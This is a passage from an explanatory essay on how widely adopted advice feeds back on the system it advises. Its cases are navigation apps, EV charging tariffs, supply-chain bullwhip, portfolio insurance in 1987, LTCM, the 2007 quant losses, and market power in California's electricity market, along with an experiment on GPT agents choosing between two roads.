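| 12.5% | 45 | 67.5 | 64.7 |
| 25% | 50 | 70 | 65 |
| 62.5% | 65 | 77.5 | 69.7 |
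| 100% | 80 | – | 80 |

The app shortens the average trip until a quarter of drivers have it, and lengthens it after that. But at every level of adoption, app users arrive at least 5 minutes before the others. A company that compared the two groups would conclude that its app was working well, even when the city would be better off without it.

### How much selfish routing can cost

In *How Bad is Selfish Routing?*, Roughgarden and Tardos (2001) proved a limit on this kind of loss. If the delay on each road rises linearly with traffic, total travel time when all drivers pick their own fastest route is at most 4/3 of the lowest total a central planner could achieve. In the example, a planner would send 500 cars over the link, for an average trip of 64.7 minutes. The 80-minute average when drivers choose for themselves is 1.24 times as long.

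A bound like this would suit a verifier, because it holds for a road network of any shape and doesn't require predicting who goes where. But the proof assumes that each driver is a negligible share of the traffic, that drivers know the travel times exactly, and that they have settled into an equilibrium where nobody gains by switching. (Roughgarden and Tardos relax the first two assumptions in extensions of the model.)

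The assumption of linear delays matters a lot because real roads slow down abruptly near capacity. Suppose a highway always takes an hour, and a shortcut takes xᵖ hours when a share x of drivers use it. The shortcut never takes more than an hour, so selfish drivers all choose it and take an hour. With p = 1, a planner would send half of them each way, and the average would be 45 minutes, which gives the ratio of 4/3. With p = 10, the shortcut stays fast until it is nearly full. A planner would send 79 percent of drivers there, and the average would be 17 minutes, so selfish routing takes 3.5 times as long. The ratio has no upper limit as p grows. Even without linear delays, Roughgarden and Tardos proved that selfish drivers never take longer in total than a planner would need for twice as much traffic.

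### Navigation apps in cities

Cornacchia, Pedreschi and colleagues (2024), in *The Traffic Concentration Effects of Urban Navigation Services*, simulated the morning rush hour in Florence, Milan and Rome. They raised the share of cars that follow a commercial service's routes from 0 to 100 percent in steps of 10. The other drivers took roughly the fastest route, with small random errors. In heavy traffic, the cars used 4 to 14 percent fewer road segments at full adoption than at zero adoption.

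The researchers measured carbon dioxide emissions, which reflect congestion but are not the same as travel time. In Rome, emissions were lowest when 20 percent of cars followed Bing Maps, 40 percent followed Google Maps, or 70 percent followed TomTom's fuel-saving routes. At higher shares, Bing Maps eventually raised emissions by 9.1 percent compared with no adoption, and Google Maps by 2.2 percent. In Milan, Google Maps and the TomTom services reduced emissions all the way to full adoption, by 19 to 22 percent. Cornacchia and colleagues suggest that the services sent drivers onto major roads that were already busy in Rome but lightly used in Milan.

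The simulated services based their routes on typical traffic, so they couldn't react to jams that their own users caused. Live apps can, and they may spread drivers out more. In Google's own simulation of Salt Lake City, which Cornacchia and colleagues cite, Google's routing reduced travel time by an average of 6.5 percent.

An app can also move traffic onto roads that are poorly suited to it. *Integration of Information Patterns in the Modeling and Design of Mobility Management* (2017) describes a simulation of drivers leaving the I-210 freeway in Pasadena, California, for city streets. Travel times on the freeway and the streets became equal when about 17 percent of drivers used an app. At that point, another driver who leaves the freeway saves no time but adds traffic to streets with stop signs and traffic lights.

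### Reacting to yesterday's traffic

Drivers who react to old information may never reach the equilibrium that the 4/3 bound assumes. In *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026), 50 AI agents running on the same GPT model chose between two identical roads for 60 rounds. Each road took 20 minutes plus 80 minutes times the share of agents on it, so an even split gave everyone a 60-minute trip.

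At first the agents knew only their own recent travel times. In one run, a random split of 21 to 29 became 29 to 21 in the second round. In the third round, all 29 agents on the busier road switched to the other road, where 19 of the 21 had stayed, so 48 of the 50 ended up on the same road. The crowd kept moving back and forth, and travel times in the typical run averaged 96 minutes. This was 1.6 times the best possible average, well above 4/3, even though the delays were linear.

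When the researchers announced which road had been less crowded the day before, the average fell to 64 minutes. They then added a warning that many drivers would probably see the same tip and switch. Nearly all the agents now avoided the recommended road and stayed on the crowded one, and the average rose to 95 minutes. The warning worked much better when only some agents got it. In groups of 20, where the rest saw the previous day's travel times instead, the results were:

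| Agents warned | 0 | 5 | 10 | 15 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average trip (minutes) | 71 | 65 | 69 | 80 | 95 |

All-human groups stayed close to an even split, with or without the warning, so a world model fitted to human drivers would not have predicted the problem. In mixed groups of 15 agents and 5 people, the people increasingly took the road that the agents avoided. The people averaged 44 minutes, while the agents averaged 80. The size of the effect depends on the AI model. Two other model families shifted in the same direction but didn't settle on one road.

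### Charging when the cheap hours begin

Many utilities sell electricity more cheaply at night to move demand out of the evening. Suppose 100 homes in a neighborhood each have an electric car that needs two hours of charging at 7 kW, and power is cheap for eight hours from 10 p.m. If the charging is spread evenly over those hours, about 25 cars charge at once and draw 175 kW. If every charger starts when the price drops, they draw 700 kW at 10 p.m. Heat pumps and thermostats set to start heating at the same hour make the spike worse, because the houses have all cooled down and need heat at once.

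Bailey, Brown and colleagues (2025), in *Electric Vehicles and the Energy Transition*, measured this in a field experiment in Alberta, Canada. In July 2023 they randomly assigned 202 electric cars to three groups. Owners in the first group earned 3.5 Canadian cents per kilowatt-hour for charging at home in off-peak hours, mainly at night. In the second group, software scheduled the charging, and owners earned the same reward at any hour. Owners in the third group charged their cars as before.

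Too few homes in the area had electric cars to overload real equipment. Bailey and colleagues therefore put the cars into groups of 10 and calculated what would have happened if each group had shared a neighborhood transformer, the device that feeds a handful of homes. For owners with the off-peak reward, overloads fell by 70 percent in peak hours but rose by 133 percent off-peak. These estimates imply that total overload across the day grew by only about a tenth, since most of it moved from the evening to the night. But the researchers found that the new spike was higher, with the average maximum demand on a transformer 24 percent above the control group's.

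With scheduled charging, maximum demand was 17 percent below the control group's. Peak overloads fell by 66 percent, with no increase at night. Owners overrode the software in fewer than 1 percent of charging sessions. But 20 of the 70 cars in this group left the experiment, compared with 9 of 70 in the off-peak group. Nine of the 20 left after password problems with Tesla's system, so it is unclear how many owners disliked the program.

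Randomizing start times is a simpler remedy. *Smart Charging Without Rebound Peaks* (Hirth, 2026) reviews 44 studies of how price-responsive charging affects local grids. In one, Jones and colleagues simulated ten American feeders, the lines that carry power into a neighborhood. The peak on the residential feeder rose by 20 percent when cars started charging as soon as the cheap period began, but fell by 5 percent when start times were random. In another, Wu and colleagues simulated an Australian feeder where every household car was electric and all owners used the night tariff. The tariff overloaded 34 of 56 transformers, compared with 5 under a flat price. Starting the cheap period at different times for different customers avoided the overloads.

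The number of cars matters here, as it did on the roads. Turk and colleagues, whose study is also in Hirth's review, simulated a Massachusetts feeder and found that the new night peak exceeded the old evening peak once 15 percent of households had electric cars.

### When the price reacts to the charging

Some utilities let the retail price follow the wholesale price hour by hour. Bailey and colleagues expect this to make the local problem worse, because it shortens the cheap period. Hirth argues that most simulations exaggerate the danger, because 34 of the 38 in his review hold wholesale prices fixed. If millions of cars charge in the cheapest hour, the price in that hour rises, so some of them move to other hours.

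He simulated 100 German households, half of them with cars that charge when power is cheap and can sell it back when it is expensive. The neighborhood's peak demand rose by 260 percent when prices were fixed at their 2025 levels, but by 5 percent when prices responded to the whole country's charging. Both figures adjust for the extra electricity the cars use. Without that adjustment, the second increase would be about 25 percent. Here the fixed-behavior model errs on the safe side, because it predicts an overload that price changes would mostly prevent.

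The 5 percent depends on cars being spread evenly across the country. When Hirth put them in only a quarter of neighborhoods, the peak there rose by 78 percent, because the national price no longer reflected how crowded the local grid was. He also assumes that electricity retailers correctly anticipate how their customers' cars will respond, and notes that, anecdotally, today's retailers do not.

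Bailey and colleagues are probably right about the next few years, when electric cars will be concentrated on a few streets. Hirth's result applies to a later period, when the fleet is large and evenly spread, and only to prices that move with the market. A night tariff that a utility sets months in advance stays low at 10 p.m. no matter how many cars start charging then.

### The bullwhip effect in supply chains

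Firms in a supply chain can amplify a small change in demand even when each follows a sensible rule. Orders often vary more than sales, and the variation tends to grow with distance from the customer. Lee, Padmanabhan and Whang (1997) analyzed the causes of this "bullwhip effect" in *Information Distortion in a Supply Chain*.

Suppose a shop, a wholesaler and a factory each keep one week's sales in stock. Every week, each firm replaces what it sold and adjusts its stock to match the latest week's sales. Its order is therefore

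this week's sales + (this week's sales − last week's sales).

In week 2, customers start buying 110 boxes a week instead of 100, and they continue at that level.

| Week | Customers buy | Shop orders | Wholesaler orders | Factory orders (materials) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 2 | 110 | 120 | 140 | 180 |
| 3 | 110 | 110 | 100 | 60 |
| 4 | 110 | 110 | 110 | 120 |
| 5 | 110 | 110 | 110 | 110 |

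A lasting 10 percent increase in sales makes the factory order 80 percent more materials than usual one week and 40 percent less than usual the next. Each firm doubles the initial jump in the orders it receives because it treats those orders as a sign of future demand, although half of the jump is a one-time addition to its customer's stock.

Slow deliveries make the swings larger, because firms then need more stock. If each firm keeps k weeks of stock, it multiplies the first jump in the orders it receives by 1 + k. If k is 2, the extra 10 boxes become 30, then 90, then 270.

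Amplification shrinks if all three firms can see what customers buy and base their stock on that. Their orders in week 2 are then 120, 130 and 140, and all three return to 110 in week 3. Some amplification remains because each firm still has to add 10 boxes to its stock.

*The Bullwhip Effect in Supply Chains*, a companion article by the same researchers, describes how Procter & Gamble executives noticed the effect in orders for Pampers diapers. Shop sales fluctuated only moderately, but the variation in distributors' orders surprised the executives.

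Lee and colleagues identify other causes besides the forecast updating shown in the table. Firms stockpile during discounts, and they order extra when they expect a shortage, as the pharmacists did when the drug depot cut its stock. Firms also batch their orders, saving them up to fill a truck or waiting for a monthly planning run.

Batching also shows how industry totals can hide the effect. Suppose eight wholesalers each sell 10 boxes a week and order 40 every fourth week. Each one's orders swing between 0 and 40 while its sales stay constant. If two of them order each week, the factory receives a steady 80 boxes a week. If all eight order in the same week, it receives 320 boxes and then nothing for three weeks. Monthly industry orders would total 320 boxes in both cases. A modeler who checked only the monthly totals could find no amplification and still choose a factory stock that runs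 out in the week when all eight order.

### The number of adopters and the delay

In all three settings, people react to a signal (a travel time, a price or an order) that doesn't yet include everyone else's reaction. Traders who copy a profitable strategy have a similar problem. A world model can reveal this danger only if it includes how many people follow the advice and how long their actions take to change the signal.

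The two roads in the AI experiment can show why it needs both. Suppose a share a of drivers follow an app that recommends whichever road was less crowded yesterday, and everyone else splits evenly. The recommended road then carries a share (1 + a)/2 of the traffic, and tomorrow the app will recommend the other one. Using the same travel times as before, in minutes,

app users' trip = 60 + 40a

average trip = 60 + 40a².

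If one driver in a hundred has the app, its users lose 24 seconds and the average trip time hardly changes. If half have it, their trips take 80 minutes and the average is 70. If everyone has it, every trip takes 100 minutes. But if the app counts cars continuously and sends each driver to the road that is emptier at that moment, trips take 60 minutes however many drivers use it. The version with delayed counts would therefore wrongly pass a test on a model that had the right number of users but no delay, or the right delay but only one user.

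The relevant delay differs between systems. *Braess' paradox in the age of traffic information* (2020) describes drivers overreacting because the travel times they receive are out of date, possibly by minutes. With a night tariff, the delay lasts until the utility revises its prices, and in a supply chain it includes the delivery time.

Historical data rarely cover high adoption, so the modeler has to simulate it. To prove a policy is safe, the verifier should check every adoption level up to the highest the owner will allow. Checking only the two extremes would miss the best level when it lies in between, as it did for Google Maps in Rome and for the warned AI agents.

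## Trading strategies that failed as more traders adopted them

Traders usually test a strategy on historical prices and assume they are price takers, meaning they could have traded any amount at those prices. This is nearly true for one small fund. But a profitable strategy attracts imitators. Because they follow similar rules, they tend to want to sell the same assets on the same day, and only the first few get the quoted price.

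### How portfolio insurance worked

A put option is the right to sell something at a fixed price. If a pension fund owns puts on its stocks and the stocks fall below that price, the seller of the puts has to make up the difference. Portfolio insurance, which became popular in the 1980s, tried to copy this protection by trading. According to option theory, a fund that sells stocks as the market falls and buys them back as it rises, in the right amounts, ends up with about as much money as if it had owned a put.

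Vendors used computers to calculate how much each client should hold in stocks and in cash at every market level. Most adjusted their clients' exposure to stocks by trading stock-index futures, contracts whose value follows a stock index, because this was faster and cheaper than trading hundreds of separate stocks.

An insured fund had to find buyers while the market was falling, whereas the owner of a real put has a seller who has promised to pay. Suppose the market falls 10 percent and, under the model, a fund that started with $100 million in stocks should sell a fifth of them, now worth $18 million. If other insured funds sell first and push the price down another 10 percent, this fund gets only $16.2 million, which is $1.8 million less than in the model, and the lower price means it has to sell more.

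### When the selling dies out and when it grows

Suppose insured funds own a share a of the stock market and sell h percent of their stocks for each 1 percent fall in price. Suppose also that selling 1 percent of the whole market lowers the price by k percent, where k is 1 divided by the sum of the elasticities in the price-impact formula. A 1 percent fall then causes a further fall of

m = a × h × k percent,

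which causes another of m² percent, and so on. If m is below 1, an initial fall of d percent ends up as

d × (1 + m + m² + …) = d / (1 − m).

If m is 1 or more, each round of selling is at least as large as the one before. Prices keep falling until the insured funds have nothing left to sell or new buyers arrive.

The Presidential Task Force on Market Mechanisms (1988), which investigated the crash of October 1987 for President Reagan, published figures for a and h. Its report is often called the Brady report, after its chairman. Funds had insured $60 billion to $90 billion of stocks, which was about 2 to 3 percent of the market. A typical model called for selling more than 20 percent of a portfolio after a 10 percent fall, so h was at least 2. With a at 2.5 percent and h at 2, the outcome depends on k:

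| Price fall from selling 1% of the market (k) | m | What a 10% fall becomes |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.05 | 10.5% |
| 10% | 0.5 | 20% |
| 15% | 0.75 | 40% |
| 20% | 1 | No limit |

Adoption matters just as much. The task force reports that insured assets more than quadrupled during 1987. With a quarter as much stock insured and k at 15, the same 10 percent fall would have grown to about 12 percent and stopped. A test of portfolio insurance on 1986 data could therefore have been accurate for that year's level of adoption.

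Pension funds that bought portfolio insurance typically put more money into stocks because they expected to be able to sell quickly if the market fell. This extra buying helped push prices up before the crash.

### October 1987

On Wednesday, October 14, the US government announced a trade deficit about $1.5 billion larger than markets had expected. The same day, members of Congress announced a bill to end tax benefits for corporate takeovers. Stock prices fell, and insured funds began to sell. The table's third column leaves out market makers, who buy and sell all day to keep a market going.

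| Date | Futures sold by portfolio insurers ($ million) | Share of futures sales | Stocks sold by portfolio insurers in New York ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 14 | 534 | 14% | – |
| October 15 | 968 | 19% | 257 |
| October 16 | 2,123 | 26% | 566 |
| October 19 | 4,037 | 43% | 1,748 |
| October 20 | 2,818 | 38% | 698 |

By Friday evening the market was down about 10 percent. Under the models, the funds should have sold at least $12 billion of stock by then, but they had sold less than $4 billion. One vendor told a client to sell 70 percent of its remaining stocks on Monday. Other traders could see that the insured funds had fallen behind, and some sold first, hoping to buy back at lower prices. The Dow Jones index fell 22.6 percent on Monday, October 19.

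The selling in futures spread to stocks through *index arbitrage*, in which traders buy whichever is cheaper and sell the other. On Monday afternoon the New York Stock Exchange's order system became so overloaded that many arbitrageurs stopped. Futures then fell far below the value of the stocks they represented, which frightened stock buyers away.

On Tuesday, the Chicago futures exchange stopped trading at 12:15 p.m., which cut most portfolio insurers off from the market, and the Dow rose 125 points in the next 45 minutes. When futures trading resumed, the insurers started selling again and the Dow lost almost 100 points in half an hour. The halt was close to an experiment, but it also removed the alarming futures price from traders' screens, so the rebound isn't a measure of how much the insurers' selling mattered by itself.

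The task force blamed an "illusion of liquidity," in which the market had enough buyers for any one fund's sales but far too few for all the funds' sales combined. It recommended coordinated trading halts and price limits.

### How much of the crash the selling explains

Many economists thought the sales were too small to matter. Hayne Leland and Mark Rubinstein, the academics most closely associated with portfolio insurance, pointed out that insured funds had sold only 0.2 percent of the value of the stock market on October 19, and asked how that could lower prices by 20 percent. Studies of individual stocks suggested that k was at most about 1. Michael Brennan and Eduardo Schwartz used a theoretical model to calculate an effect about a hundredth the size of the actual fall.

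Kyle and Obizhaeva (2023), in *Large Bets and Stock Market Crashes*, argue that those studies can't be extended to the whole market. By their measure, a day of trading in index futures corresponds to about 225 days in a typical individual stock, because so many more separate decisions to buy and sell occur in it. Selling 5 percent of one day's futures volume is therefore like selling 5 percent of a stock's volume every day for 225 days. They fitted a price-impact formula to about 400,000 large orders for American stocks from 2001 to 2005 and applied it to several crashes:

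| Crash | Actual fall | Their prediction | Prediction with k = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1929 | 25% | 46% | 1.4% |
| 1987 | 32% | 17% | 0.6% |
| 2010 "flash crash" | 5.1% | 0.6% | 0.03% |

For 1987, the prediction corresponds to a k of about 27. At that value, m is above 1, so prices might have fallen even further if the funds had sold the full amount their models specified. This assumes that the price effect is proportional to sales.

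The formula is rough, since it predicts almost twice the actual fall in 1929 and an eighth of the actual fall in 2010. Kyle worked on the task force's staff, so he isn't a neutral party. Still, his estimate for 1987 is much closer than the conventional one, and economists who attributed that crash to news have struggled to find any important enough to explain it. Forced selling probably explains a large part of the 1987 fall, though the evidence doesn't establish that it explains most of it.

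The economist Robert Shiller objected in *Portfolio Insurance and Other Investor Fashions* (1988) that many insured funds would have sold anyway, since nobody needs a computer to sell in a falling market. In his survey, 10.2 percent of institutional investors had some policy of selling to limit losses, but only 5.5 percent used portfolio insurance. He also thought that making such selling more visible could help other traders profit by buying against it.

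If he is right, the invention of portfolio insurance deserves less of the blame. The modeler's problem is much the same either way, because the price depends on how much people sell after a fall, whether a computer or a nervous manager decides. Counting only the users of one program would underestimate *a*.

### Long-Term Capital Management

Long-Term Capital Management (LTCM), a hedge fund founded in 1994, typically bought the cheaper of two similar bonds and bet against the more expensive one, expecting the gap between their prices to narrow. It didn't try to predict whether markets would rise or fall. Its partners included Myron Scholes, who had helped develop the option theory behind portfolio insurance and had concluded in a 1972 study that large stock sales hardly affect prices.

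The price gaps LTCM traded on were small, so it borrowed heavily to make the trades worthwhile. The President's Working Group on Financial Markets' *Hedge Funds, Leverage, and the Lessons of Long-Term Capital Management* (1999) reports that LTCM earned about 40 percent in both 1995 and 1996, and slightly less than 20 percent in 1997. LTCM then returned $2.7 billion to investors but kept its positions about the same size. That left it with $4.8 billion of capital supporting about $125 billion of assets, a ratio of more than 25 to 1.

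Borrowing makes h much larger. Suppose lenders let a fund hold at most $25 of assets for each $1 of capital, and it has $100 of assets and $4 of capital. If the assets lose 1 percent, $99 of assets and $3 of capital remain. The fund can now hold only $75 of assets, so it has to sell $24 worth. That makes h 24, compared with about 2 for the insured pension funds. Even if k is only 1, m reaches 1 once funds like this own about 4 percent of a market. LTCM alone held more than 5 percent of all outstanding contracts in several futures markets, and well over 10 percent in a few.

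LTCM thought it was safe because it had spread its money over many markets whose prices had rarely moved together. A fund with 100 equally risky, uncorrelated trades has 10 percent of the risk it would have with all its money in one trade. That figure rises to 55 percent if every pair of trades has a correlation of 0.3. LTCM said its risk was about the same as that of investing in the American stock market without borrowing.

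The historical correlations LTCM used were measured when different people owned the assets. MacKenzie, in *Arbitrage*, argues that LTCM's success led other traders to copy it, until many of them held partly overlapping positions. If the same funds own Danish mortgages and Italian bonds, a loss on one can force them to sell the other, so prices that used to be unrelated start to fall together. In the notation of the response error, LTCM used correlations measured under b₀ after its own success had helped shift behavior to b(π).

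In August 1998 Russia devalued its currency and stopped paying some of its debts. Investors moved to safer assets, and traders with losses in Russia sold positions elsewhere. The hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management (LTCM) lost $1.8 billion that month, leaving it with $2.3 billion of capital and assets worth more than 50 times that. Its positions were so large that selling them would have driven prices further against it. Its lenders demanded more collateral, and some valued its positions at what they might fetch in a forced sale.

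On September 23, fourteen firms agreed to invest about $3.6 billion for 90 percent of LTCM in talks hosted by the Federal Reserve Bank of New York. The fund had estimated that its 17 largest counterparties would lose $3 billion to $5 billion if it defaulted.

The working group concluded that LTCM's models had underestimated both its risk and the effect of its own positions on markets. The imitators' effect on prices is harder to establish, because frightened investors would have moved some of these prices anyway. Kyle and Obizhaeva left LTCM out of their study because data on the size of the sales aren't available.

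### The quant funds in August 2007

In the week of August 6, 2007, several "quant" hedge funds, which chose stocks by statistical rules, had their worst losses ever, apparently without any news to explain them. The funds bought stocks their rules favored and bet against the others, so a general rise or fall in the market should hardly have affected them. The press reported losses of 5 to 30 percent for the month to date at some of the most consistently profitable funds. The chief financial officer of Goldman Sachs spoke of "25-standard deviation moves, several days in a row". This calculation mainly showed that the model behind it was wrong, because even one such move would be practically impossible in the lifetime of the universe if price changes followed a bell curve.

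In *What Happened To The Quants In August 2007?*, Khandani and Lo (2011) propose that one or more funds had to sell quickly, perhaps to cover losses elsewhere. Selling lowered the prices of the stocks those funds owned, and closing their bets against other stocks raised the prices of those stocks. Any fund with a similar portfolio lost money on both. Some of these funds then had to reduce their own positions, which spread the losses further.

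The researchers couldn't see the funds' trades, so they looked for signs of them by simulating a simple *contrarian* strategy. Each day it bought stocks that had done worse than average the day before and bet against those that had done better. The amount it invested in each stock was proportional to

−(the stock's return yesterday − the average return yesterday).

A contrarian strategy normally makes money when a burst of buying or selling ends and prices return to where they were. It loses money if a fund is still selling the next day. For example, if a fund's sales push a stock down 2 percent a day for three days, a contrarian who buys after the first day loses money on the second and third, then recovers those losses if the price bounces back on the fourth.

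In the version of the simulation that Khandani and Lo released soon after the event, the strategy lost 1.16 percent on Tuesday, August 7, 2.83 percent on Wednesday and 2.86 percent on Thursday, then gained 5.92 percent on Friday. A fund that had borrowed enough to hold positions four times as large would have lost about 27 percent in three days. If it had sold on Thursday to satisfy its lenders, it would have missed the recovery.

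The recovery is the best evidence that forced trading caused the losses. If investors had learned something bad about the companies the funds owned, those stocks should have stayed down. A rebound within a day or two suggests that sellers needed cash and that others bought once the selling stopped.

In minute-by-minute data, Khandani and Lo found signs of a brief sell-off on August 1, from 10:45 to 11:30 a.m., and a longer one on August 6, from the opening until 1 p.m. Both began with financial stocks and with portfolios based on two common measures, a company's book value relative to its share price and the momentum of its earnings. Starting August 8, some market makers also seem to have temporarily withdrawn their money, which would have raised k just as funds needed to sell.

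This account remains a conjecture, as the researchers say, because nobody has published the funds' trades. Cliff Asness, whose firm AQR was caught in the episode, also attributed it to funds cutting their borrowing. In a working paper that Time excerpted, he first pointed to how large the moves were. He had a stake in showing that his firm's stock-picking was sound, but the recovery also supports his explanation.

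### Profits that shrink after publication

Imitation can also erode a strategy's profits without a crash. In *Does Academic Research Destroy Stock Return Predictability?* (2016), David McLean and Jeffrey Pontiff examined 97 company characteristics that academic papers had linked to higher or lower future stock returns. For each one, they compared returns during the period the original paper studied, between the end of that period and publication, and after publication.

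McLean and Pontiff compared the returns of published trading strategies in the original data with their returns in two later periods. Returns were 26 percent lower between the end of the original data and publication, and 58 percent lower after publication. A strategy that originally earned 1 percent a month would thus have earned 0.74 percent before publication and 0.42 percent afterward. Some of the first drop may be due to luck, since researchers who try many predictors tend to publish those that happened to work well in their data. McLean and Pontiff treat 26 percent as the most that luck could explain and attribute the remaining 32 percentage points to investors who read the papers and traded on them.

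They also found that after publication, returns from a predictor became more closely correlated with returns from other published predictors. Investors who use one published predictor probably use several, so the same investors end up holding strategies that were unrelated in the original data. This shared ownership made the losses at quantitative funds in August 2007 possible.

In *Anomalies across the globe* (2020), Heiko Jacobs and Sebastian Müller examined 241 predictors in 39 stock markets and found a reliable decline in returns after publication only in the United States. They suggest that barriers to this kind of trading keep foreign markets partly separate. If so, most of the American decline comes from trading, because a decline caused by luck in the original data should have appeared in the other countries too. These differences between countries also mean that a modeler can't apply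 the 58 percent decline to every market.

### Similar AI models and similar trades

If many investors use the same AI model, they may buy and sell together without copying or even knowing of one another. In April 2025, the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned that wider use of AI could lead firms to take increasingly correlated positions and act alike under stress, making shocks worse. The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators internationally, had listed a similar risk in November 2024. Neither body was reporting a measured effect on prices.

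*Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI* (2025), by Anne Lundgaard Hansen and Seung Jung Lee of the Federal Reserve, reports more reassuring results. Hansen and Lee reran earlier laboratory experiments on human traders with large language models as the traders. Each trader gets some private information about an asset's value and can see what earlier traders did. Traders herd when they ignore their private information and follow the others. The AI traders relied on their own information more than people had, which suggests that they might cause fewer bubbles. But in situations where following the others was the best choice, the researchers could induce the AI traders to herd by explicitly telling them to maximize profit.

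Herding of this kind is only one way for trades to become similar. The traders in the experiment had different private information, whereas a thousand funds using one model may all read the same news and reach the same conclusion at the same moment. The road experiment by Ezaki and colleagues is closer to this case, since 50 agents running on one model kept crowding onto the same road, but it involved no asset prices. (Trading algorithms might also learn to avoid competing with one another, which is a separate problem.)

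Even slight similarity between funds' trades can matter when there are many funds. Suppose 100 funds each place an order that is typically about $10 million, and each is as likely to buy as to sell. If their decisions are unrelated, most orders cancel out, and the typical imbalance between buying and selling is $100 million. If the orders of any two funds have a correlation of 0.1, the imbalance is $330 million, and if all the funds place the same order, it is $1 billion.

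Testing one fund's model can't reveal how closely its orders correlate with those of other firms' models. A regulator could estimate this correlation by giving many firms' models the same day of news and prices and comparing their orders. The test should include days when prices fall sharply, because models that trade differently on ordinary days may all have the same instruction to limit losses.

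## How sellers bid against the market rules in California, 2000–2001

Unlike the portfolio insurers and quant funds, which lost money when their own trades moved prices, a power company with market power can profit from raising the price, by offering less power or asking more for it. In the summer of 2000, wholesale electricity prices in California were nearly 500 percent higher than in the same months of earlier years (Joskow and Kahn 2002, *A Quantitative Analysis of Pricing Behavior In California's Wholesale Electricity Market*). The auction software still found the cheapest way to meet demand given the bids it received, but many of those bids were far above what the power cost to produce.

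### The market California built

California opened its wholesale market in April 1998. The three large utilities, Pacific Gas & Electric (PG&E), Southern California Edison and San Diego Gas & Electric, sold most of their gas-fired plants. By July 1999, five other companies owned about 70 percent of the state's fossil-fuel capacity, and the largest of the five owned 17 percent.

The Power Exchange ran an auction for each hour of the next day. Buyers and sellers submitted bids, and the auction set the price where supply met demand. Every seller whose bid was accepted received that price. About 85 percent of the state's power was sold this way. The state's grid operator, the Independent System Operator (ISO), ran a separate real-time market that covered the difference between what companies had scheduled and what customers used.

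Paying everyone the same price gives a small seller a reason to bid its true cost. If its plant costs $30 per MWh to run and the price is $50, it earns $20 per MWh whether it bid $30 or $45. A higher bid can't change the price, and it might leave the plant idle in an hour when it could have run at a profit. If every seller is a price taker like this one, bids equal costs, and software that minimizes the total of the bids also minimizes the true cost of power. A verifier could prove this about California's auction, but the proof would assume that sellers were price takers.

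Other rules made that assumption less safe. Most customers paid a frozen retail price, so they had no reason to use less power in expensive hours. The utilities paid the wholesale price and used the difference to pay off old investments. This worked well until the wholesale price rose above the retail price. The utilities also had to buy their power through the Power Exchange, at most a day ahead, so they had few long-term contracts.

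The ISO capped the price in its real-time market. This also held down the Power Exchange price, because buyers would not pay more today for power they could buy tomorrow at the cap. The cap was $750 per MWh in May 2000, and the ISO lowered it to $500 in July and $250 on August 7. From December 8, sellers could bid above $250, but those bids did not set the price for everyone else.

### What an indispensable seller can charge

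Suppose demand is 1,000 MW in some hour and customers will use that much at any price. One seller's rivals have 700 MW between them, and every plant costs $30 per MWh to run. The market can't do without the seller's last 300 MW, which makes it a *pivotal* seller. If it bids $30, the price is $30 and it earns nothing above its costs. If it bids the $250 cap, the software has to accept, and it earns

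300 × ($250 − $30) = $66,000 an hour.

The seller's rivals also receive $250 per MWh, so buyers pay $250,000 for power that cost $30,000 to make, even though the software chose the cheapest combination of bids. A world model that used bids from hours with plenty of spare capacity would have predicted a price of $30, so the response error is $220 per MWh.

A seller can be pivotal without being large. Suppose demand is 1,000 MW and ten sellers own 105 MW each, for a total of 1,050 MW. Any nine can supply only 945 MW, so each seller is pivotal for the remaining 55 MW. A seller that bids the cap earns $12,100 an hour, while the other nine sell all their capacity at the same price and earn $23,100 each. Each seller would prefer that another bid high, but would do it alone rather than earn nothing, so they don't need to collude. If demand fell 6 percent to 940 MW, no seller would be pivotal and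 competition could bring the price back to $30.

A seller that isn't pivotal may still gain by withholding power. Suppose a company owns 400 MW that costs $30 per MWh to run, in a 10,000 MW market where the price is $60. If it shuts down 50 MW, the grid needs plants that cost up to $90 per MWh, and the price rises to $90. The company's hourly profit rises from 400 × $30 = $12,000 to 350 × $60 = $21,000. Buyers pay $300,000 more an hour. Almost all of that is a transfer from buyers to sellers, because replacing the 50 MW wastes at most $3,000 worth of fuel an hour.

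Long-term contracts weaken these incentives. If the pivotal seller had already sold its 300 MW for $40, it would earn $3,000 an hour whatever the auction price, so a $250 bid would gain it nothing.

### Measuring market power

*Measuring Market Inefficiencies in California's Restructured Wholesale Electricity Market* (Borenstein, Bushnell and Wolak, 2002) estimated what the price would have been in each hour from June 1998 to October 2000 if every seller in the state had been a price taker. The estimates were possible because the old regulated system had left detailed records on each plant.

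First, they calculated the running cost of every fossil-fuel plant from its efficiency, the price of fuel, its maintenance costs and, in the Los Angeles area, the price of pollution permits. They ranked the plants from cheapest to most expensive. Then they worked out how much demand these plants had to meet by subtracting imports and the actual output of nuclear, hydroelectric and other plants from total demand. Lower prices would have attracted fewer imports, so they used importers' bids to estimate how much power they would have supplied.

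The competitive price is the running cost of the last plant needed to meet demand. Plants break down at random, so the researchers simulated each hour 100 times with different breakdowns and averaged the resulting prices. Using each plant's average availability would have made the price too low, because losing a plant on a hot day raises the price by more than having an extra one lowers it.

The table breaks down what buyers spent from June to October of each year. Competitive rents are the profits that cheaper plants would make even without market power, because every seller receives the price set by the most expensive plant in use.

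| $ million | 1998 | 1999 | 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competitive production costs | 715 | 950 | 2,428 |
| Competitive rents | 532 | 708 | 2,101 |
| Market power | 425 | 382 | 4,448 |
| Total spending | 1,672 | 2,041 | 8,977 |

Spending on wholesale electricity rose from $2.04 billion in the summer of 1999 to $8.98 billion a year later. Production costs accounted for 21 percent of the increase, competitive rents for 20 percent and market power for 59 percent. As in the withholding example, most of the $4.4 billion attributed to market power was a transfer from buyers to sellers. An estimated $350 million of it went to the extra cost of running more expensive plants.

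They also found that sellers hadn't become more aggressive. In the late summers of all three years, the gap between price and cost was about the same for any given level of demand on the state's fossil-fuel plants. But that demand rose from an average of 5,690 MW in late summer 1999 to 10,007 MW in late summer 2000. Total use had grown by only 6 percent, while imports had fallen by almost half.

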